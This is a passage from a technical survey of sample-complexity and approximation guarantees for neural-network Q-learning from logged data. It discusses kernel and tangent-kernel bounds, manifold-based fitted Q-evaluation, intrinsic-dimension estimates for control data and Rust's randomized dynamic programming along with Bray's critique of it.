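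$$\kappa H^3\big(|A|^{1/4}n^{-1/4}+m^{-1/2}\big),$$

up to logarithms, where κ averages root-mean-square density ratios. Total reward here runs up to H. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of ε takes about $\kappa^4H^8|A|\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples per step, and no exponent contains d.

Long and colleagues prove the same rate for kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of similarities to the data points. The function class is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and its norm again measures complexity. A kernel built from random neurons fixes the distribution of the neurons' directions in advance. The Barron class is the union of these kernel classes over all possible distributions, so in high dimension it is much larger than any one of them.

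This result has limited implications for offline learning because the algorithm queries a simulator at states and actions of its choice, while an offline learner has only a fixed log. With a simulator, the learner can arrange good coverage. If it starts from evenly spread states and uses the states that follow, κ grows only like √d, under a further condition on the dynamics.

The constant $B_p$ can also grow exponentially with d. It is at least as large as the density ratio between the next-state distribution and the reference. With 24 coordinates in a unit cube and noise of standard deviation 0.1, this ratio is at least about 10¹⁴ whatever the reference distribution. The number of samples in the bound grows at least as fast as $B_p^2$.

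The dimension-free rate also applies only to average errors. Long and colleagues note that, even in these classes, guaranteeing an error of ε at every point takes at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples. They therefore need a finite set of actions, because choosing the best action from a continuum in many dimensions requires accuracy at individual points. A follow-up by Long and Han, *Perturbational Complexity by Distribution Mismatch* (2021), shows that when rewards come from a high-dimensional kernel class, learning can suffer the curse of dimensionality even if the transitions are known and the actions are finite. This happens because a function can be small on average over the samples and still large in places where some policy goes.

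### Guarantees for networks trained by gradient descent

The results so far assume that the learner finds the best network in the class. The guarantees below for gradient descent apply to the very wide networks mentioned earlier, whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like its linear approximation around the random starting weights. The kernel of this approximation, the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture and the distribution of those weights.

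Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, used this to study Q-learning on T successive transitions from a fixed policy. Up to logarithms and constants, the mean squared error of a network of width m is at most

$$H^2\,\mathrm{dist}^2+T^{-1/2}+m^{-1/6},$$

where dist is the distance from $Q^*$ to the linearised networks. Reducing the last term to 0.01 takes a width of 10¹². The distance is the term that could depend exponentially on d, and the theorem leaves it open. Xu and Gu expect it to vanish as the network gets wider. But they keep the weights within a ball whose radius shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$, while the gradient grows only like $m^{1/2}$, so the output can change by no more than a bounded amount at any width. For a general $Q^*$ the distance therefore need not vanish.

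Their assumption on the logging policy is also demanding. It requires the mean square of the greedy action's gradients to be at most 1/γ² times that of the logged actions' gradients, in every direction of weight space and for any weights that determine the greedy action. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.02.

For a fixed log, an earlier method for one-step problems by Nguyen-Tang and co-authors computes a lower confidence bound from the network's gradients. This means inverting a matrix with a row for every weight. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023), in *VIPeR*, avoid the matrix and extend the guarantee to many steps:

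1. Divide the K logged episodes into H equal groups, one for each step, and work backwards from the last step.
2. At each step, train several networks by gradient descent on the same targets, each with different random noise added.
3. Use the minimum of their predictions as the Q-function. The networks disagree most where data are scarce, so the minimum is pessimistic there.

Because of this pessimism, the log needs to cover only what the optimal policy does. The loss is of order $\kappa H^{5/2}\tilde d/\sqrt K$. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ measures how many directions of the kernel's feature space the data occupy. For a linear Markov decision process, it equals the number of features.

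For the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a worst case of $\tilde d\approx(K/H)^{(d+1)/(2d)}$. This grows slightly faster than √K, so with that value the bound never shrinks, however large the data set. The true worst case appears to be larger still. The estimate uses eigenvalues that fall like $k^{-d}$, where k is the frequency, but it doesn't count the roughly $k^{d-2}$ independent patterns at each frequency. Counting them raises the exponent to (d − 1)/d, or 0.97 for 30 inputs. Nguyen-Tang and Arora stress that $\tilde d$ can be much smaller on actual data, so the guarantee is useful only for data sets where $\tilde d$ is small.

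The required width is at least of order $(K/H)^{10}H^2$. With 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, each regression uses only ten transitions, yet the required width is about $10^{14}$.

### Why these guarantees miss the stages

The compositional rates depend on adapting features to the target, which a network in the tangent-kernel regime cannot do. To learn a function of the first coordinate alone, an efficient network turns its neurons towards that axis. In the tangent-kernel regime, neurons stay close to their random starting directions, and in 24 dimensions only about one random direction in 90 million lies within 30 degrees of a given axis. The completeness condition in *VIPeR* also excludes such targets, because it limits how much weight a function may place on any one direction.

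The kernel is also unchanged by rotation, so it cannot favour the coordinate axes. It gives equal weight to all of the roughly 17,000 independent patterns of degree four in 24 variables, so it needs on the order of 17,000 samples to learn the degree-four part of any function, even one that depends on a single coordinate. For degree six, the number is about 457,000.

Networks of ordinary size may well do better, because their weights change appreciably during training. Nguyen-Tang and Arora tested one-step problems with 16 inputs in which the reward is a cosine or a narrow bump along one hidden direction per action, which is a composition with t = 1. Networks with two hidden layers of 64 units clearly beat linear models, but the experiment did not include a tangent-kernel regression, so it cannot show whether the networks found the hidden directions. The results do cast doubt on the kernel's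 measure of uncertainty, because a crude version that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix sometimes did better than the full one.

On the D4RL control benchmarks, a variant of VIPeR had the highest average score of seven methods, 78.2 against 74.4 for the next best. It used networks with 256 units per layer, did not split the data, and needed an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions to learn any good policy. These results support the idea of taking a minimum over noisy networks, but the theory does not explain them.

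Most proofs that gradient descent finds a few hidden directions cover a single regression with Gaussian inputs. In fitted Q-iteration, the target changes every round and contains the previous network's errors, so those proofs do not apply directly.

### Supplying the structure by hand

If the parts are known, training does not have to find them. Lee and colleagues (2026) give each stage of a repeating cycle its own Q-function, which takes only that stage's variables as inputs. The exponent in the sample requirement then depends on the number of variables in the largest stage. With four stages of six variables each and α = 2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁵ samples per stage. For a single network that receives all 24 variables, with zeros for those that belong to other stages, they derive a rate that corresponds to 10¹⁴ samples.

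They also present a lower bound for the single network, but it assumes that approximating the target on the logged inputs is as hard as on the full 24-dimensional cube. The padded inputs lie only on four of the cube's six-dimensional faces, and on each face the target depends on only six variables. A single network could therefore have the same exponent as the separate ones.

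## Data that lie on a low-dimensional set

The value functions in the previous section were simple, but their inputs could be any point of a d-dimensional cube. Real inputs are far more limited. A 64×64 colour image of the Walker contains 12,288 numbers, and nine numbers determine all of them: the robot's horizontal and vertical position, the tilt of its torso and the angles of its six joints. Nearly every other array of that size looks like static and never appears in a log. A network only has to be accurate on images that appear, so the number of grid cells it needs might depend on nine dimensions instead of 12,288.

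The Walker's 24 state numbers are also redundant, though much less so. The learner's inputs leave out only the horizontal position from the physics engine's 18 numbers, and the remaining 17 determine all 24. The seven extra numbers come from giving the angles of seven body parts as both a sine and a cosine.

### Manifolds, reach and Minkowski dimension

The intrinsic dimension d* is the dimension of the set that contains the inputs. The usual model for that set is a manifold, which means that a smooth map with a smooth inverse can flatten a small neighbourhood of each point into a piece of ordinary d*-dimensional space. A circle in the plane is a manifold of dimension 1, and the surface of a ball has dimension 2.

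The reach of a manifold measures how sharply it bends and how close it comes to itself. It is the largest r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has only one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from all its points. Two parallel flat sheets 0.02 apart have reach 0.01, and a curve with a corner has reach zero.

A set has Minkowski dimension d* if covering it takes about $\varepsilon^{-d^*}$ balls of radius ε, for small ε. The set need not be smooth. Halving the radius doubles the number of balls for a curve, with or without corners, and multiplies it by 2¹⁷ for a set of dimension 17. If a set consists of pieces with different dimensions, its dimension is the largest of these. The Walker's data probably consist of such pieces, since the robot has fewer free coordinates with a foot planted than in mid-stride.

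The difference matters for images. Suppose a bright dot moves along a row of pixels, and each picture divides the dot's brightness between the two nearest pixels. The pictures form a curve, so their Minkowski dimension is 1. But in pixel space the curve turns by 120 degrees at every pixel, so its reach is zero. Blurring the pictures rounds off the corners and gives a positive but small reach.

For a target with smoothness α along a manifold, the classical sample size becomes $\varepsilon^{-2-d^*/\alpha}$. The table uses α = 2 and ε = 0.1 and ignores constants. Its last row uses two successive images because a single image does not show speed.

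| Input | d | d* at most | Samples, from d | Samples, from d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, state only | 24 | 17 | 10¹⁴ | 10^10.5 |
| Walker, state and action | 30 | 23 | 10¹⁷ | 10^13.5 |
| Walker as two 64×64 images | 24,576 | 18 | 10¹²²⁹⁰ | 10¹¹ |

The exponential growth is now in d*, which is still a large number for a walking robot.

### Flattening the set patch by patch

Ji and colleagues, whose coverage measure appeared earlier, adapt the grid construction for smooth functions to a manifold. Their network works like this:

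1. Cover the manifold with balls whose radius β is less than half the reach. Inside each ball the manifold is a single, gently curved patch.
2. For the ball with centre $c_i$, project the input onto the d* directions in which the manifold runs at $c_i$, and rescale the result to fit in a unit cube. The map is $\phi_i(x)=a_iV_i^{\top}(x-c_i)+b_i$, where the columns of $V_i$ are those directions. It is linear, so one layer computes it.
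3. Split the target into one piece per patch, using smooth bumps that add up to 1 on the manifold. In the flattened coordinates, each piece is a function of only d* variables, and N local polynomials approximate it with an error of order $N^{-\alpha/d^*}$.
4. Compute the squared distance from the input to $c_i$, and use it to switch the piece off outside its ball.
5. Add up all the pieces.

The switch in step 4 is necessary because the projection can send distant points to the same place. On a circle, the projection for a patch at the top also maps points at the bottom onto that patch's coordinates. Computing the distance means squaring all d coordinates, so the computation a switch needs grows only in proportion to d.

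N grows like $\varepsilon^{-d^*/\alpha}$. The number of patches does not depend on ε, but it is of order $A/\beta^{d^*}$, where A is the manifold's surface area. With A = 1, β = 0.05 and d* = 17, that is about 10²² patches, so a manifold that bends sharply can be as hard to handle as one with more dimensions.

### Fitted Q-evaluation on a manifold

Ji and colleagues use this construction to bound the error of fitted Q-evaluation with convolutional ReLU networks, the usual choice for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so values run up to H. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and fits one network per step, each to its own batch of K independent transitions. The expected error in the policy's value is at most

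$$C\,H^2\,\kappa\,K^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d^*}}\log^{5/2}K,$$

where κ is the average over steps of $\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}}$, with the restricted divergence defined earlier. An error of ε therefore takes about

$$K\approx H^{4+2d^*/\alpha}\,\kappa^{2+d^*/\alpha}\,\varepsilon^{-2-d^*/\alpha}$$

transitions per step, up to logarithms.

The theorem assumes that every state-action pair lies on one manifold with positive reach. It also assumes that the Bellman update of every network in the class has Besov smoothness α along the manifold, with α ≥ d*/p + 1. For the Walker's 23 dimensions, α must be at least 12.5 when p = 2, but only at least 1 when p = ∞. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues used a similar condition, but the smoothness they required grew with d.

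The bound still depends on the input dimension d. The constant C contains the factor $d^{3\alpha/(2\alpha+d^*)}$, so d and K enter together as $(d^3/K)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d^*)}$, and the required K grows like d³. For an image of 18,000 numbers, d³ is about 6 × 10¹². This growth is polynomial, so it is not a curse of dimensionality in the strict sense, but a K of that size would exceed any realistic logged dataset.

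For ordinary feed-forward networks, Ji and colleagues prove a version in which C depends on d only through log d. This version has an additional term of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, so K must be well above d but need not exceed d³. The exponent is the same for convolutional and feed-forward networks, so the convolutional proof shows no benefit from sharing weights across positions.

The network in the theorem is also far deeper than those people train. It has about $K^{d^*/(2\alpha+d^*)}$ blocks, each with a number of layers proportional to d. For K = 20,000, d = 18,000, d* = 4 and α = 2, this gives 141 blocks and roughly 2.5 million layers.

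### The CartPole test

Ji and colleagues tested the prediction on CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. Four numbers describe its state: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The learner received images instead, with either 18,000 or 4,500 numbers each. Episodes had 100 steps, with zero reward after the pole fell. The policy under evaluation had a true value of about 65.2, which they computed by running it in the simulator. The logs came either from that policy or from a mixture that followed it 80% of the time and otherwise acted at random. The table gives the average estimate and standard deviation over five random seeds.

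| K per step | Same policy, 18,000 numbers | Same policy, 4,500 numbers | Mixture, 18,000 numbers | Mixture, 4,500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 64.6 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 68.0 ± 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 65.1 ± 1.2 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 2.0 |

Quadrupling the number of pixels made no visible difference, as the theorem's exponent suggests. A bound based on d = 4,500 would already be useless at these sample sizes. Still, the experiment is a weak test of the theory.

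When the log comes from the policy under evaluation, the learner doesn't need a Q-function. A network that returned the average target at every step, whatever its input, would give the right answer, because the average rewards of the 100 steps add up. With K = 5,000 and rewards between 0 and 1, that sum has a standard deviation of at most 0.07. The trained networks' estimates had a standard deviation of about 2, so nearly all of their error came from training rather than the limited sample.

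The mixture is a better but still mild test, because the logged actions still follow the target policy at least 80% of the time. A network that ignored its input would return the value of the mixture policy. Without that value for comparison, readers cannot tell how much the images contributed to the estimates.

K also understates the sample size because it counts transitions per step. The first row uses 500,000 transitions, each from a separate episode. An array with three colour channels holds only one still picture, which omits both speeds. The inputs therefore have an intrinsic dimension of two, not four, and are not Markov.

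The experiment never varied d*, the quantity in the exponent. The two resolutions also had different filter sizes, strides and learning rates. When K quadruples, the standard deviations fall by factors between 1.6 and 2. With α = 2, the theorem predicts factors of 1.4 for d* = 4 and 1.6 for d* = 2, and five seeds are too few to distinguish these.

### How many dimensions control data have

It is clear from the physics that a robot's images have few dimensions, but less clear whether the states themselves fill all of theirs. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove that the states a learner attains from a given starting state concentrate near a manifold of dimension at most $2d_a+1$, where $d_a$ is the number of action variables. For the Walker, which has six action variables, this limit is 13, compared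 with 17 dimensions for the full state.

The argument expands the state in powers of the elapsed time t. The first-order terms move the state along the system's own drift and along one direction per action variable. The second-order terms add one more direction per action variable, because the effect of an action changes as the state moves. These $2d_a$ directions and the curve traced by the drift give the bound.

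The theorem holds under narrow conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, smooth and linear in the action.
- The policy is a two-layer network of infinite width that stays linear in its weights, and it learns in tiny steps with access to the true gradient of the Q-function.
- All trajectories start from the same state and last only a short time δ, and the result ignores terms of order δ³.

Offline logs usually violate the last condition because they contain whole episodes from many starting states. Many logging policies also add random noise to each action for exploration. For the Walker, three steps of independent noise involve 18 random numbers, enough in principle to spread the states over all 17 dimensions.

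An earlier paper, *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2022), gave a tighter bound of $d_a+1$, which is seven for the Walker. Tiwari withdrew the paper in August 2024 because of a problem with one of the proofs, so that bound remains unproved.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the set of states in four simulated robot tasks, using a method by Facco and co-authors that compares each state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d*-dimensional set, the second distance is more than x times the first with probability $x^{-d^*}$. For example, it is more than double with probability 1/4 if d* = 2 and 1/131,072 if d* = 17. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios of the two distances gives an estimate of d*. In all four tasks the estimate was below $2d_a+1$ and far below the number of state variables.

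A further check used a chain of 3 to 10 state variables in which a single action pushes the last variable, and each variable drives the one before it. A controller that can vary its action freely over time can steer this system to any state. But 1,000 random network policies, which choose the action from the current state alone, produced states with an estimated dimension of at most three, which is again $2d_a+1$, since $d_a=1$ here.

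These measurements cover states visited by individual policies. In the robot tasks, the policies had finished training, and a trained robot tends to repeat the same gait. Offline learning depends on the logged data, which could span many more dimensions if they come from a mix of good, bad and noisy policies.

A very low dimension can even be a bad sign. If one deterministic policy produced the whole log, the action is a function of the state, so the state-action pairs have no more dimensions than the states. This makes the regression easier, but the log contains no information about any other action. The concentrability is therefore infinite for a policy that acts differently.

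### Nearest neighbours adapt too

Ji and colleagues attribute their fast rate to neural networks' ability to adapt to the geometry of the data. Much older methods can also do this. Kpotufe proved in 2011 that nearest-neighbour regression converges at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension around the query point, even when that dimension is unknown.

If all n observations lie on a d*-dimensional set, about $nh^{d^*}$ of them lie within a distance h of a typical point, so the earlier calculation for averages over small cubes holds with d* in place of d. For a Lipschitz target, the squared error is then of order $n^{-2/(d^*+2)}$. Kernel regression, which weights observations by their distance, adapts to d* for the same reason. The nearest of 100,000 points is about 0.62 away in 24 dimensions, 0.51 in 17 and 0.06 in four.

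Shen and Yang prove a similar result for online learning in deterministic tasks. They estimate the value at a new point x as

$$\hat Q(x)=\min_i\big\{Q(x_i)+L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\big\},$$

where the $x_i$ are past observations and L depends on how fast $Q^*$ and the next state can change. The average loss per episode falls like $K^{-1/(d^*+1)}$ over K episodes. For their 20×20 image of a car, described earlier, reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 10⁶ episodes, ignoring constants. With d = 400 in place of d* = 5 it would take 10⁴⁰¹.

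The proof assumes that distances between images match distances between the underlying states up to a factor C. Pixel distances match state distances poorly. In the moving-dot example, shifting the dot by one pixel changes the image as much as shifting it by 100 pixels. C must then be at least 10, whatever the units, and the Lipschitz constant in the bound is multiplied by about C⁴, which is 10,000 when C = 10.

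### What networks add

Adapting to d* is therefore not an advantage specific to depth. Networks have other advantages, including better use of smoothness. The network bound improves with every increase in α, while simple averages gain little when the target has more than one derivative. For the Walker's 17 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the network bound requires 10¹⁹ samples at α = 1 and 10^10.5 at α = 2. Fitting a local plane instead of an average would also use the extra smoothness, but in pixel space a plane has 12,289 coefficients, so the method must first find the few directions in which the manifold runs.

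Networks can also ignore variation that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the Walker moves in front of a video with 50 independently changing properties. The intrinsic dimension of a single image rises from 9 to 59, and a nearest-neighbour method now matches images largely by their backgrounds. The Q-function still depends only on the robot in the image. As with the staged functions of the previous section, a network that learned the relevant features could keep its convergence rate.

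### Noise off the manifold

Cameras and sensors add noise, so real inputs lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. Strictly speaking, this raises d* to d, because noise in every coordinate spreads the data over a full-dimensional region. But the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the data still grows like $\varepsilon^{-d^*}$ until ε approaches the size of the noise, and only then like $\varepsilon^{-d}$. For a general target, the error should fall at the fast rate until the estimate resolves details as small as the noise, and then hardly at all.

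The total noise can be large even when each pixel looks clean. If each of 12,288 pixels has noise with standard deviation 0.01, the image moves a distance of about 1.1. The construction of Ji and colleagues then fails if the balls around the manifold have radius less than 1.1, because the noisy image lies outside all of them, step 4 switches every piece off, and the network returns zero. Wider balls would solve the problem only if the reach is well above 1.1, since otherwise an image may have several equally plausible nearest points on the manifold.

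The projection in step 2 is much more robust, because only about 0.03 of the displacement of 1.1 falls along the manifold's nine directions and the projection discards the rest. The noise affects nearest neighbours more. It adds about 2.5 to every squared distance, which by itself does not change the order of the neighbours. But the amount added varies randomly by about 0.03, so the method cannot rank neighbours that are closer than about 0.18.

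### Reducing the dimension before learning

One can also compress the inputs first, rather than rely on the network to find the low-dimensional set. *Deep Spectral Q-learning with Application to Mobile Health* (Gao, Shi and Song, 2023) does this for data from wearable medical devices. Its example is a data set of 12 patients with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks, in which a sensor records blood glucose every five minutes, while meals and exercise are recorded much less often. With one treatment decision per hour, each decision comes with 12 glucose readings, and the data set has only about 16,000 decisions.

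Gao and colleagues stack the frequent readings into one long vector, compute its covariance matrix, and keep the few directions with the largest variance (principal component analysis). Fitted Q-iteration with sparse ReLU networks then takes as inputs the vector's projections onto these directions, called scores, and the infrequent measurements. Replacing 12 readings with two scores would divide the classical sample size by 10⁵ at α = 2 and ε = 0.1. They prove that the resulting policy's average return converges to the optimal one, with a bound that combines approximation and estimation error. They recommend this method over ad hoc summaries such as the hourly average, which can discard useful information.

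Principal components work well for readings that rise and fall together, such as successive glucose values, but far less well for curved sets. For example, pictures of a dot moving along a row of 100 pixels have intrinsic dimension 1. If the dot sits on one pixel at a time and visits all of them equally often, 99 directions have the same variance, so half the components capture only about half the variance.

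The method also requires the mean and covariance of the readings to stay the same over time. It chooses directions without using the rewards, so it may discard a brief, sharp fall in glucose that accounts for little of the variance but is the reason to change a dose. If the discarded scores help predict the next state, the compressed state is no longer Markov.

Faster sensors raise d without limit, and in the limit the input is a whole curve. Even a simple set of curves can then have no finite intrinsic dimension. One example is the set of all curves on the unit interval that start at zero and have slope between −1 and 1. If we divide the interval into steps of length ε and give a curve slope 1 or −1 on each step, we get $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ curves, any two of which are more than ε apart somewhere. The covering number therefore grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

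A Q-function that is only Lipschitz can take a separate value near each of these curves, so learning it requires at least about 1,000 samples for ε = 0.1, a million for ε = 0.05 and 10³⁰ for ε = 0.01. If the curves are smoother, with bounded second derivatives, the exponent is of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of 1/ε, and the number for ε = 0.01 falls to about 1,000, ignoring constants.

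## Small networks for Q-functions with simple rewards and dynamics

The Walker's physics engine and reward formula are both short programs. Together they determine $Q^*$, so one might hope for a compact network for $Q^*$ even though it is not smooth, additive or confined to few dimensions. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse, 2025) proves a version of this. If ReLU networks of size polynomial in d and 1/ε can approximate the reward and the dynamics, networks of polynomial size can also approximate $Q^*$.

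### What the theorem assumes

The next state is $t_a(s,\xi)$, where a is the action and ξ is a random vector that does not depend on the state. The theorem considers a family of such problems, one for each state dimension d, and requires the following:

- The actions are finite in number, and neither they nor γ change with d.
- The reward is at most polynomial in d, and its slope is at most a constant K for every d.
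- For fixed a and ξ, the map $t_a$ stretches distances by at most a factor Λ, with γΛ < 1.
- Networks with polynomially many weights approximate the reward and $t_a$ to within ε, times a power of d, at every state and noise value.
- The expected size of the next state is bounded over all current states. (A more general version relaxes this and allows unbounded rewards.)

Then for every probability distribution μ over states there is a ReLU network with at most $c\,d^c\varepsilon^{-c}$ weights whose root-mean-square error under μ is at most ε. The constant c is the same for all d, ε and μ.

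The theorem does not require a smooth transition density, so it covers deterministic dynamics. It also covers some problems that the structural assumptions discussed earlier did not. One is a version of the row of interacting variables. Each of the d variables moves to the average of itself and its two neighbours, plus noise and a term that depends on the action, and the result is clipped to a fixed range. Repeated Bellman updates mix all the variables, but a small network computes one step of the dynamics exactly, and the averaging gives Λ ≤ 1.

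The condition γΛ < 1 is restrictive for robots. At γ = 0.99, it lets small differences grow by at most about 1% per step, and they can easily grow faster when a robot loses its balance. The condition also excludes the digit-shifting task of Dong and colleagues, where $Q^*$ has exponentially many linear pieces.

### Why nested sampling costs too much

The proof turns an algorithm for computing $Q^*$ into a network. The simplest such algorithm simulates M next states for every action. It estimates the value of each next state by applying the same method with one fewer round, then averages the estimates for each action. For n rounds, this takes about $(|A|M)^n$ simulated transitions, where |A| is the number of actions.

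This cost is not exponential in d, because the error of an average of M samples is of order $1/\sqrt M$ in any dimension. However, an error of ε requires M to be about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and n to be about log(1/ε)/log(1/γ). The exponent therefore grows as ε shrinks, and the cost grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

### Spending few samples on the expensive terms

Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, reduced the cost with a multilevel scheme. Let $Q_0=r$, let $Q_l=T^*Q_{l-1}$, and write $V_l(s')=\max_b Q_l(s',b)$. Since the intermediate terms cancel,

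$$Q_n(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_0(s')]+\gamma\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\mathbb E\big[V_l(s')-V_{l-1}(s')\big].$$

The later terms take a lot of computation to simulate, but they need fewer samples for the same accuracy because they are small: successive rounds of value iteration differ less and less. The scheme therefore uses $M^{n-l}$ samples for term $l$. With $n = 3$ and $M = 100$, it uses a million samples of $V_0$, which require only rewards, 10,000 of $V_1-V_0$ and 100 of $V_2-V_1$. It estimates the values inside each term recursively, in the same way.

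One sample of term l takes about $M^l$ operations, up to a factor that grows exponentially with l, so all the terms together take at most about $(4|A|M)^n$. Unlike in nested sampling, M can stay fixed as ε shrinks. If M is large enough for the given γ and |A|, each round multiplies the error bound by a fixed factor below 1. The number of rounds n then grows like log(1/ε), and the total number of operations is a power of 1/ε.

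The table shows the number of simulated transitions for two actions and γ = ½, ignoring constants. The multilevel scheme uses M = 2,048, so each round multiplies the error bound by 0.56.

| Error ε | Nested sampling | Multilevel scheme, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| 0.01 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ |
| 0.001 | 10⁶³ | 10⁵¹ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹¹⁶ | 10⁶⁸ |

The multilevel bound is lower only for very small errors.

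### Turning the scheme into a network

A ReLU network can carry out every step of the scheme:

1. Its first layer attaches a noise sample to the state. The sample is a list of fixed numbers, which the network stores as biases.
2. Copies of the transition and reward networks compute the next state and the reward.
3. The identity max(u, v) = σ(u − v) + σ(v) − σ(−v) gives the larger of two numbers exactly. Repeating it about log₂|A| times gives the maximum over all actions.
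4. The output weights form the averages and differences.

The samples sit side by side, so the width grows like $(4|A|M)^n$, while the depth grows only in proportion to n.

The network is random because its biases are sampled. Its expected squared error is at most ε² at every state, and so also on average over μ. Some choice of biases must therefore have an average squared error of at most ε², and the proof uses those biases. The same argument gave small networks for Barron functions. The chosen biases depend on μ, and the network may have large errors at individual states.

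Approximating the reward and dynamics also introduces an error. Here the proof uses γΛ < 1, which limits the slope of $Q^*$ to K/(1 − γΛ), so a small error in the next state changes the value only slightly.

### How large the polynomial is

The number of weights in a fully connected network grows with the square of its width. In the example with two actions and γ = ½, the bound is therefore at least $\varepsilon^{-34}$. At γ = 0.99, even the best choice of M gives about $\varepsilon^{-4100}$, and the exponent of d in the bound is more than three times as large.

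$Q^*$ is Lipschitz under these assumptions, so an ordinary grid construction on the unit cube needs about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights, which is often fewer than the theorem's bound. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is smaller only when d exceeds about 64,000, even ignoring its constants. Beck and colleagues warn that their method may become impractical as γ approaches 1. These numbers come from one proof, and much smaller networks may exist, but the theorem does not explain why a network with 73,985 weights can work for the Walker.

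### Why the lower bounds still hold

The lower bounds for smooth functions come from grids of independent bumps. If the reward were such a grid, no small network could approximate it, and the theorem would not apply.

Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. If the weights of the reward and dynamics networks are not too large, polynomially many bits are enough to describe both functions. The reward and dynamics determine $Q^*$, and small changes in them change $Q^*$ only slightly, so polynomially many bits also describe $Q^*$ to within $\varepsilon$. Describing a general Lipschitz function to the same accuracy takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ bits.

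### From a small network to one learned from data

The network in the proof contains the reward and transition networks, which an offline learner does not have. The theorem shows that a good network exists, but not how to find it from logged data.

A covering-number argument suggests that a modest amount of logged data could be enough to choose a good network. The class has $S=c\,d^c\varepsilon^{-c}$ weights, and its log covering number is about $S$ times the depth, up to logarithmic factors. Regression to root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ would then need about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times the log covering number in samples, which is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. A guarantee for offline learning requires three more pieces.

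The theorem gives a polynomial bound on the number of weights but doesn't bound their size. This gap looks easy to close, because the VC dimension doesn't depend on their size. The depth is also polynomial, since it cannot exceed the number of weights.

**Representing the targets in every round.** In fitted Q-iteration, each target is the Bellman update of a fitted network f, not of an exact iterate $Q_l$. Averaging f over about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ simulated next states approximates this update, but the resulting network is about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times larger than f. If the class grows by this factor in every round, its size increases exponentially with the number of rounds, as the number of samples does in nested sampling. If the class has a fixed size, errors may grow from round to round, as in the two-state example of divergence.

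This can be avoided when the dynamics are deterministic, because minimising the Bellman residual then has no double-sampling bias and the class only has to contain a good approximation of $Q^*$. The theorem holds for every μ, so one can choose μ to be an equal mixture of the logged states and their successors. The resulting network has a small residual on the logged data. Assuming exact minimisation over the class, a polynomial number of samples, multiplied by powers of H and κ, should be enough to find a similar network.

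**Coverage.** Nothing in the theorem limits κ, which can grow exponentially with d.

For random dynamics, no published theorem appears to provide all three pieces under these assumptions. Fan and colleagues' finite-sample bound requires every Bellman update to keep the staged structure, and Qi does not claim convergence for Q-learning from samples. Even a theorem on sample size would not settle whether the network can be learned efficiently, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn every network of polynomial size from examples.

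### Rust's random grid

Economists studied a similar question in the 1990s for problems where the reward and dynamics are known and the only difficulty is computation. *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1997) considers problems with states in the unit cube, finitely many actions, and rewards and transition densities that are Lipschitz in the current state. A lower bound by Chow and Tsitsiklis implies that every deterministic method needs about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ operations for such problems in the worst case.

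Rust draws N random points $s_1,\dots,s_N$ uniformly from the cube and replaces the Bellman operator with

$$(\Gamma_NV)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N V(s_k)\,p(s_k\mid s,a)\Big],$$

where p is the transition density. (A variant rescales the densities so that the weights add up to 1.) Each round needs V only at the N points, and the same formula then gives the value at any other state. The method therefore avoids interpolation, which is subject to the curse of dimensionality even for random algorithms.

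The expected error is of order $d/\sqrt N$, so N must be about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, and each round compares all pairs of points. For d = 24 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 57,600 points and about three billion pairs per round, compared with 10⁴⁸ operations for a deterministic method.

### Bray's objection

One of the constants is a bound $K_p$ on the transition density, and N grows with $K_p^2$. For 24 coordinates with the noise from the Barron-class example, $K_p$ is about 10¹⁴, which raises N by a factor of 10²⁸ or more. Nearly all of the random points are in regions where the next state is very unlikely to be.

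Bray (2022) proved in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* that Rust's class requires all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables to behave almost like independent uniform random numbers.

A polynomial $K_p$ has this effect because the relative entropy between the next state's distribution and the uniform one is at most log $K_p$ and at least the sum of the relative entropies of the individual coordinates. If $K_p=d^2$, the coordinates' relative entropies average at most 2 log(d)/d. A coordinate with that average value, if spread evenly over part of its range, would have to cover at least 77% of it at d = 24, 91% at d = 100 and 99.8% at d = 10,000. The current state can then have almost no influence on most coordinates of the next one.

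### Whether the objection carries over

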